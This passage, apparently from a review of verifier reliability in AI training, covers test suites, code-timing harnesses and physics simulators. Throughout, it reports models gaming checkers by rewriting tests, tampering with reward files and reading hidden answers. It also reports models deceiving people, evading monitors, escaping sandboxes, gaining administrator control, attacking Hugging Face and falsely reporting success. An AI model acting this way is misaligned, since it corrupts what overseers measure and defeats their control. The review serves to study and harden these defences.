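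With one prompting method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, yet caught fewer faults. The tests often used an input on which the faulty program went wrong, but they gave an incorrect expected result. The difference in faults caught doesn't come from writing fewer tests or running less of the program. *Coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a suite runs, cannot reveal incorrect expected results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that coverage is a poor predictor of whether tests written from buggy code catch the bug.

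*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that the models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also wrote the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90.

The models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study missed three quarters of their own faults even when they wrote tests without seeing any code. No model wrote tests for another model's programs, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these misses came from shared misunderstandings. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that a second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes if both use the same model, but leaves open whether a different model is needed.

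*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite changes how some function behaves. Four models wrote test inputs and repairs, and the researchers compared every combination of test writer and repairer. A model's own tests accepted no more of its wrong repairs than other models' tests did, and the strongest model's tests worked best. But this comparison covers only 21 tasks, and the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The models also wrote only the inputs, while the old program supplied the expected results. A model therefore couldn't build a wrong expected result into its tests, which may be why using a different model made so little difference.

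Model-written tests also reject many correct programs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request. The last column of the table gives $J$, a correct program's chance of passing minus a wrong one's.

| Test writer | Correct program passes | Wrong programs fail | $J$ |
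|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | −0.31 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 0.26 |

These values of $J$ are rough, because the wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 projects per model and the two rates cover different sets of projects. Still, none of the four models' suites would give a strong training signal, and the two with a negative $J$ could point training in the wrong direction.

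Rajan found a similar problem when trying to repair weak suites. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known exploits, and Rajan ran them on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six defective tests and found a bug in each, such as importing from the wrong place or expecting the reverse of a function's documented behaviour. Adding such a test to a reward would make every correct solution fail, and the policy would learn nothing from the task.

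Asking another model to check the tests did not solve this. In one run, the model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Developers can run each test on the reference fix and remove those that reject it, but they also need to run each test on the exploit, because some tests accept both. Of the 42 approvals that Rajan could check for tests already filtered against the reference fix, 16 were for tests that blocked nothing.

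### Hidden, generated and repaired tests

A policy that can see the tests can write a table of the tested inputs and their expected results. This would be a general shortcut for programming, like listing the labels in the train tasks. Hiding the tests makes it much harder. Rajan's attacker succeeded on two of 62 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, and only after reading the checker's code. But hidden tests can still miss honest mistakes. They also offer less protection if the policy has seen the original project during training, as GPT-5.2 had.

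Generated inputs address the gaps more directly, and which inputs are chosen can matter more than how many. In Chen and colleagues' study, checks on typical inputs let through 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the update's release notes, cut this to 6.5%. Adding three inputs from a model that saw only the notes and the visible requirements cut it to 7.0%.

The benefit was smaller for the strongest model's mistakes. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The second result is based on few wrong programs. If it holds more widely, developers will need to keep improving their test suites as the policy gets better.

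This approach needs a trustworthy source of expected results. An old version of the program can supply them after an update, and a reference solution can supply them for a textbook problem, but a new feature may have neither. A *property-based test* needs no exact results because it checks a rule that every correct output must follow. For a sorting function, the output has to be in order and contain the same items as the input. The renaming check for train rules works the same way. A wrong program can still pass if the rule is too weak to exclude its output.

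Developers can also look for gaps in a checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the checker, which means feeding it many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. Zhang's audit needs only 16 sampled programs per problem and a stricter test suite for comparison. The audit's scores for individual problems correlated at 0.80 with the share of falsely accepted outputs during training. Of the 250 problems, 18 accounted for about half of the falsely accepted outputs, so repairing a few suites could remove much of the error.

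In Zhang's runs, stricter tests barely improved the final policy, so such repairs would mainly have made the training reward a more accurate measure of progress. The repairs should matter more where a general shortcut exists, as in the train tasks. Rajan shows that much of this work can be automated if the reference solution has to pass each new test and the wrong patch has to fail it. This procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data.

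## Running the model's code and measuring the result

Unit tests need someone to supply the expected results. Running a program also produces information that nobody has to write in advance, such as how long it took, how much memory it used and which files it left behind. A developer who wants faster code can therefore reward the model for shorter run times.

Measurements from running code don't depend on the policy's own assessment of that code, which is often wrong. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps. Agents that failed had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Timing slow code shows that it is slow even if the policy rates it as fast. Measurements should therefore share few errors with the policy, although, like any test suite,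 they cover only the inputs that the harness runs.

To measure the result, however, the checker has to run a program that the policy wrote, whereas software that matches answers against a key only reads the policy's output. The program can do whatever the machine allows, including interfere with the software that scores it.

### What a submitted program can attack

A program can distort the *measurement*, for instance by making the timer miss some of the work. It can change the *harness* so that it reports a pass whatever happened. Or it can access the *stored result*, either the file that holds the reward or the one that holds the expected outputs. Zeng and colleagues found working attacks of each kind while hardening early versions of their checkers.

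| Target | What the submitted code did | Result before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Saved its outputs and returned them when an input came up again | 194× speedup (reference solution: 38×) | Alter the inputs on every timed call |
| Harness | Supplied its own test runner, which reported every test as passing | Step passed | Load the checker's test runner first |
| Stored result | Rewrote the reward file from a background process | Step passed | Send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to |
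| Stored result | Read the expected outputs from the disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run the code without permission to read them |

### Timing code

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside programmers soon reran some of the kernels and could not reproduce the reported speedups. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Selecting the highest-scoring programs was enough to find the exploit, without training a model.

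A similar problem came up in reinforcement learning later that year. The developers of CUDA-L1, a model trained to write GPU kernels, found that its code moved work onto a parallel queue that the timer didn't wait for, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. They changed the timer to wait for every queue.

In Zeng and colleagues' speed tasks, the reward for a step is

$$r = c \cdot v$$

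Here $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct, and $v$ is 1 if the speedup exceeds the reference solution's. Each is 0 otherwise, so wrong code should earn nothing however fast it runs. The flaw in Sakana AI's harness undermined the correctness check. The saved outputs in the table are correct, so they pass that check, but the timer measures a look-up instead of the encryption.

One false reading can be enough to earn the reward, because the speedup is a geometric mean over several functions, with any slowdown counted as 1. If three of four functions are no faster and the fourth appears 194 times faster, the mean is $194^{1/4}$, or about 3.7.

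### A test file the policy can edit

Programming agents need permission to edit files, which sometimes include the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task to study how training affects a policy's use of that permission. The policy must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that holds the problem and the file that holds the test, and its reward depends on whether the test passes. Because the task is simple arithmetic, a separate program can compute the true reward exactly.

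Of eight models first trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic even though the loophole was available to them.

Developers often begin with *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. O4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats. Models trained on these solutions almost never cheated at first, but reinforcement learning made cheating common in several of them, starting within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most probable next token, and on 85.0% when it sampled.

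The hack rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B. However, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% when it learned from a set of 2,000 solutions of which 5% were hacks. Those 100 hacks were fewer than in the original set, so the share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number.

The hacks got into the data because the filter used the same test that the policy could later exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues used the exact score to remove them before distillation, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition. A checker that accepts bad solutions can therefore harm a policy through its training data, before reinforcement learning begins.

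The habit also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval and had another model look for programs written only to satisfy the visible tests, for example by copying values from them. Among the programs that passed, the share of such hacks rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it.

### What makes hacking likely

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) gave two small models write access to the function that tests their solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The prompt did not tell them to use this access. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

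For about ten steps, many outputs rewrote the test function but still failed, because the new tests included checks that the policy's own solution could not pass. Then, until about step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that it went back to rewriting the test function, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. Both models followed this pattern in all five repeats.

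By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed write access, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without write access.

The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did return. Limiting the number of correct outputs that could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner. Unprovable Lean statements make exploits easier to learn for the same reason.

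*Breaking Bad* (2026) measures a signal in the internal activations of finished models that tracks how badly a task is going. The signal rises before the model cheats, and it is higher in runs that end in cheating than in runs that fail without it. This correlation alone doesn't show that the signal causes the cheating.

Hacking doesn't always spread so quickly. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable checker and trained Qwen3 models on them. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew only a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

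Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-8B, one of the models EleutherAI used, and it ended up hacking 75.2% of the time. The likely reason, as in the unit-test experiments, is that only one study had a general shortcut. Wu and Tang's loophole was the same on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems required many different exploits, some of them difficult.

The model family also affects how often a model uses exploits it wasn't fine-tuned on. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models, two from each of two families, on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B in fewer than 5%.

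### Hacking in production training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes how Anthropic gave a model information about certain hacks, then trained it in the company's real coding environments where those hacks worked. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that learning to hack made the model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

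*Inoculation prompting* worked better. The developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means disobeying instructions. This limits the wider harm but leaves the checker just as exploitable. Khalifa and colleagues found that in an arithmetic task, the method nearly eliminated hacking once they dropped the instruction. However, it lowered the true reward early in training, and the policy only partly recovered.

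Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar problems in training that was not designed as an experiment. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

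By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what these flaws could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The public models Anthropic tested did not behave as badly, and neither did the same model before this training. The experiment concentrated the flaws far more than normal training does, so it shows what they can cause but not how much they contributed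 to any real incident. Anthropic wrote in September that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

Rogero reports a more serious case at OpenAI, where models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

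### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results suggesting that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

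| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it attacks a checker, crosses a boundary, or meets a goal in a way that undermines that goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

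MIRI's review, from three months earlier, is less encouraging. Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated more than any other public model that the evaluator METR had tested on the same set of software tasks. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that Claude had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

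Both accounts can be right, because Gray Swan tested newer models. But measured cheating rates also vary widely between tests. Gray Swan's figure is 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. A post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports tentative results from another benchmark, on which the two models cheated about 10% and 30% of the time, respectively.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. On one task designed to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI calls behaviour *reward-seeking* when it follows what a model believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model could behave well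 on a test for cheating and still exploit a checker that rewards only results.

### Keeping the harness out of reach

The most direct protection is to score the work somewhere the agent cannot reach. Zeng and colleagues copy the agent's files into a separate container, rebuild the program from source, and run it as a user without permission to read the expected outputs or write the reward. They also stop all of the agent's processes before computing the score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions in a real training run. The developers scored each code change in a separate environment and removed later project history that could reveal the solution. A second model then examined the changes that passed, and any it classified as hacks received no reward.

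*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how much such hardening helps. Its tasks let agents skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the scoring functions. Hardening the environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. These figures come from finished models, so they don't show how long the defences would hold if training rewarded a model for getting past them.

Telling models not to cheat is a weaker defence. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), strict prompts reduced cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, but four of the models cheated more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places hidden solutions and tests where an agent can access them. GPT-5.6 Sol read them in 15.9% of runs, but in none when the instructions were strict enough.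 GLM-5.2, when told not to read the files, reasoned that it could still run them.

Prompts against hacking can also hurt training. Khalifa and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B not to change the tests, which stopped most of the hacking, but under the stricter of two such prompts the model's true reward fell to zero. Subtracting part of the reward for each hack reduced hacking and let the true reward keep improving. Every hack in their task involved a forbidden edit to a file, so a simple file comparison could detect it.

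Penalizing detected hacks more than ordinary failures can reduce hacking. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a stronger checker re-examined every output that had passed a test function the policy could rewrite. When detected hacks were scored as ordinary failures, successful hacks still made up 1.4% to 21.1% of outputs across three runs. Scoring a hack below a failure, by the same margin that a pass scored above one, eliminated successful hacks in all three runs and reduced attempts to at most 0.12%.

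GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so a detected hack may need a lower reward than an honest failure to be discouraged. Suppose a pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a group of eight contains seven honest failures and one detected hack. If the hack also earns 0, all eight advantages are zero and the rewards do not discourage it. If it earns −1, its advantage is −2.65, while each honest failure gets +0.38.

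A penalty works only on hacks that the stronger checker detects. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge detected clear cases of hacking very well and that additional hidden tests helped little. Subtler cases are harder to detect, and Rogero warns that penalising a policy for what its written reasoning reveals can teach it to hide its intentions and keep hacking.

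## Physics simulators

A physics simulator only calculates what would happen to objects in the world, whereas timing a program measures something that happened on a real computer. The simulator's result can therefore be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the harness.

The simulator stores a state, such as the position $x$ and velocity $v$ of each object. It works out the force $F$ on each object and moves the state forward by a short time $h$. For an object of mass $m$, the simplest rule is

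$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v + h\,\frac{F}{m}$$

This rule treats the velocity and the force as constant during each step, which causes errors. For example, a weight that bounces on a spring about 1.6 times a second, with no friction, should keep the same energy. With a step of 0.01 seconds, this rule multiplies the energy by 1.01 every step, so after one second the weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the energy still grows by 11% in one second. Working simulators use better rules, but all of them have some error that depends on the step size.

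Contact is harder to simulate than free motion because forces change abruptly when objects touch. Many simulators let solid objects overlap slightly and then push them apart. They often reduce friction to a single number per pair of surfaces, although real friction also varies with dirt, wear and speed. They may also leave out some effects entirely, such as motors weakening as they heat up. Even if the calculation is exact, the simulated motion will be wrong if people choose the wrong masses, friction values or motor strengths.

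How much these errors matter depends on how developers use the simulator. They can use it to generate questions and answers before training, so that the policy never interacts with it. If the simulator instead runs the policy's own actions or designs and scores the outcome, training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well.

### From simulated scenes to olympiad problems

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to generate an answer key. Their method, SIM2REASON, builds scenes from bodies such as blocks, pulleys and springs. The researchers combined these into units that make physical sense, such as a block hanging from a pulley, and defined how the units can connect. A program picks units at random, connects them, chooses values such as the masses, and builds the scene in MuJoCo, a simulator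 widely used in robotics research.

MuJoCo runs the scene and records velocities, energies, string tensions and other quantities over time. Sometimes a block hits a pulley or falls off a slope, which the question would not mention, so the software looks for sudden jumps in acceleration and discards the recording from that point on. It then fills in a template with a body, a quantity and a time to produce a question such as "What is the velocity of block A at time 3 s?"

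Some questions have shortcuts. For example, if a block slides on a movable wedge, a model might treat the two as one object and still get the right number. To find such questions, the software removes one unit at a time or locks a joint in place, then runs the scene again. It discards questions whose answers stay the same, which are about 15% of the total.

The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps, or about 6,400 questions, and Qwen3-30B for 100 steps. Their algorithm compares the outputs in a group much as GRPO does. An answer earned the reward if it was within 5% of the simulator's value. They then tested the models on new simulator questions and on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad.

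| Model | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after | Simulator questions, before | Simulator questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 14.8% | 17.4% |

The olympiad gains range from about 4 to 7.5 points, less than the 5 to 10 points in the paper's abstract. A gain of 4.4 points is only three or four of the 77 problems. But Qwen2.5-32B also improved on larger tests, rising from 34.4% to 52.3% on JEEBench, which draws on an Indian entrance exam, and by 3 to 4 points on two other science benchmarks.

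Some of the improvement probably has little to do with physics. Training the 3B model on ordinary mathematics problems raised its olympiad score to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from simulated physics. A run with random rewards would be a useful control, since another Qwen model improved at mathematics even when its rewards carried no information. The shortcut filter gives better evidence that the content of the questions matters, because without it the 3B model reached 7.1% instead of 13.2%.

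### Which of the simulator's errors reach the policy

The simulator's mistakes seem unlikely to resemble the policy's. In one olympiad problem, the task is to find how strong a push towards the Earth a satellite in a circular orbit needs to escape. The untrained model subtracted the push from the orbital speed. But the two are at right angles, so their squares add, and the push has to equal the orbital speed. A simulator avoids this mistake because it tracks each direction of motion separately. It also doesn't make arithmetic slips or count the same energy twice, as the untrained model did on other problems.

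The policy's own mistakes are most likely to earn a reward by falling within the 5% tolerance. Suppose two blocks with a total mass of 10 kg hang on either side of a pulley that is a solid 0.8 kg disc. Turning the disc takes as much force as accelerating another 0.4 kg, so a policy that ignores the pulley's mass gets an acceleration 4% too high, and the checker accepts it. With a 2 kg pulley, the error is 10% and the checker rejects it. Whether training corrects this mistake therefore depends on how often the program generates heavy pulleys.

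The tolerance also rewards some lucky guesses. If a policy can narrow an answer only to a tenfold range and its guesses are spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, about 4% of them fall within 5% of the correct answer. A group of eight such guesses has a 30% chance of containing at least one success.

Other errors come from a mismatch between the scene and its description. If the simulated blocks lose speed to friction that the text doesn't mention, correct reasoning can produce an answer that is marked wrong. When no output matches the simulator's answer, the policy learns nothing from the question, as with any wrong answer key. A consistent mismatch would be worse, because the policy could learn to slightly underestimate every speed. That should lower its score on real olympiad problems, so the gains there suggest that errors of this kind did not dominate.

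The policy can't exploit the simulator's physics directly, because it only submits a number. But the simulator's errors could become more like the policy's if language models build the scenes. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked a language-model agent to add three new kinds of scene. It got one right when it wrote MuJoCo files directly, and all three right, after minor corrections, when it used the researchers' scene language.

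### When training searches the simulator

In robot training, the policy has much more influence over the simulator. It usually controls motors instead of writing an answer, and the simulator runs each movement. A reward function or success test then evaluates the resulting state. The test might check whether a bottle is inside a bin.

Searches have exploited such scores for decades. In 1994 Karl Sims described virtual creatures that evolved in a simulator under selection for speed. Tall creatures could score well on land by falling over, because the fall counted as speed, so Sims let each one settle before measuring it. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

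Recent measurements mostly concern the score. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, studied systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a policy trains on it, and the model then revises the function. They scored the resulting policies with each benchmark's own reward function, whose code the model could not see. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot must walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural.

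That result is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the humanoid policies they rated looked unnatural, including the low-scoring ones. They gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. Two policies they scripted by hand are better evidence that the score is faulty. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, yet both scored about as high as the best trained policies.

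In another of their tests, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The simulator had computed this force, but the benchmark's reward did not penalise it enough, so more accurate physics would not have fixed the problem.

Success tests have similar gaps. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, describes an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks. One test counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. Other bugs were outside the tests, in how the benchmarks loaded instructions or set up the starting state. After the auditors' revisions, one policy's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last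 place to first.

A study in the same review measured how being able to read the test affects a learner. The researchers chose 16 simulated tasks whose success tests disagreed with the instructions. A learner wrote a library of skills for a fixed robot-control agent after either reading the test's code or seeing only whether each attempt passed.

| Scored by | Learner read the test | Learner saw only pass or fail |
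|---|---|---|
| The original test | 51.6% | 27.8% |
| A test rewritten to match the instruction | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Reading the code almost doubled success under the original test, but the same attempts showed no improvement when scored with the corrected test. The learner had used the code to meet the original test's particular criteria without getting better at the tasks.

### Rewards that a language model writes

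A simulator can detect whether a cup moved, but someone has to decide whether moving it is the goal. Language models increasingly make that decision. In Eureka, which set the pattern for later systems, a model writes 16 candidate reward functions at a time. The system trains a policy on each and gives the model the training statistics. Li and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments.

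Eureka ranks candidate rewards by a separate measure of success that came with the environment, which gives it some protection if the model misunderstands the task. Many newer systems have no such measure. In RoboGen, a model wrote a reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it. In AnyTask, a search over rewards led the robot to push an object it was supposed to pick up.

The policy in these examples is a motor controller, so it is unlikely to misread an instruction in the same way a language model does. Shared errors are more likely when the same language model writes both the robot's program and its success test, as with model-written unit tests.

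In SEAR, a benchmark where coding agents practise simulated robot tasks, one agent built its own test for whether it had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The test then passed on 699 later attempts, and about 91% of those passes were wrong. The agent stopped each attempt when the test passed and saved the result as a fact. Its final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

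Using separate agents to build and test simulations can help expose defects. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, coding agents build whole simulations, and another agent tries to break each one using only movements the robot is allowed to make. The testing agent found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 simulations. The success tests must also depend only on the physical state. In a fish-filleting task, a model put the uncut fish in the pan, expecting the test to check only part of it, but received no reward.

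### Three ways to measure a robot checker's errors

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a September survey of about 150 checkers for robot policies, found three ways in which researchers measure a checker's errors:

- **Agreement.** They compare its verdicts on a fixed set of recorded attempts with a reference, usually human labels.
- **The resulting policy.** They train a policy with the checker, or on data that it selected, and measure how well that policy does.
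- **Behaviour under search.** They look for attempts that the checker accepts although the robot failed.

These measurements can disagree because the same error does more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose a test wrongly accepts one failed attempt in a thousand. If a developer uses the test to compare finished policies that never trained against it, the error barely changes their average scores. But if a policy trains on the test's results, the wrongly accepted movement can become the policy's usual behaviour, and the original agreement rate is then a poor guide to the test's accuracy on that policy.

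Wan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a policy before and after training with both the checker it trained on and a panel of checkers it never trained against. The share of the improvement that carries over is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the rise in score. If the training checker's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, only a quarter of the improvement carries over. The measure misses any error that the panel shares with the training checker.

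The survey found no shared robotics benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit a learned checker. CriticHack, an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, directly compares a learned checker with a simulator. Training a policy against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 points, but it also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal improved success, and those failures rose by only 1.6 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The simulator has exact data on which object the robot moved, while the reward model infers this from images.

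Many robot studies use the same success test for training and evaluation. SimpleVLA-RL, for example, trains robot policies with GRPO and uses the simulator's success test as its only reward. If the test accepts a failed attempt, the error can raise both the reward and the published success rate.

### Narrowing the gap to reality

One common remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters during training, a method called *domain randomisation*. An exploit that depends on one exact friction value stops working reliably when the value keeps changing. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, the policy did not learn to use a trigger word that produced the false reward only half the time. Randomisation does not help when the simulator omits a physical effect at every setting, or when the test counts a bottle on the floor as a success.

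DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, offers evidence from a real four-legged robot. Li and colleagues report these forward speeds:

| Training | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no randomisation or safety instruction | 0.0 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka's reward with randomisation, best policy | 1.83 m/s |
| Human-designed set-up | 1.32 m/s |

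Changing the reward made the larger difference. DrEureka had prompted the model to write a safe reward, because a policy can raise its simulated score by overworking the motors. The ranges mattered too. DrEureka normally bases them on how an initial policy performs under different physical settings. Without that information, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to jerky or unsafe movement.

Running a policy in a second simulator could catch exploits that depend on one program's bugs or contact rules. The evidence is indirect. HARBOR, a system whose agents write robot-training code, produced policies in four simulators for four real tasks. Policies from one simulator succeeded in 0 to 2 of 10 trials per task, while those from the other three succeeded in 4 to 9. The choice of simulator matters, but the weak policies had already done badly in their own simulator, so a second one was not needed to expose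 them. A second simulator can also miss exploits of flaws that both share, such as a simplification, a wrong mass or a faulty success test.

A second simulator may be easier to use for generating answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues had language models translate some of their scene parts for Nvidia's Omniverse, and the translation worked for every part that Omniverse's physics engine supports. Developers could run each scene in both simulators and discard questions whose answers differ, though the researchers did not test this.

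Tests on physical hardware provide the most independent evidence because they don't depend on the simulator's assumptions. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, robot programs developed in simulated copies of real scenes succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The gap was much larger in a study of robotic endoscopy, where tests on recorded data appeared to support a controller but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop. A coding agent then used physical results labelled by people to raise success from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21 over four versions.

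Real trials are slow, so SureSim combines a few of them with many simulated ones. It runs some trials in both settings and adjusts the simulated success rate by the average difference. If a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and the paired trials show a 12-point drop on hardware, the estimate is 78%. The method improves precision only when simulated results predict the paired real ones well.

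The correction also applies only to the policy that the researchers tested. Suppose the policy learns to exploit the simulator during further training, and its simulated success rises to 98%. The old correction would then estimate real success at 86%, even if the policy had become worse on the real robot. Wan and colleagues point out that researchers would need new paired trials after such a change.

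Real trials also lack one of the simulator's main advantages as a checker. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a short program can test whether the bottle is in the bin. In a real trial, a camera system has to estimate the bottle's position, or a person has to look.

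## Human raters

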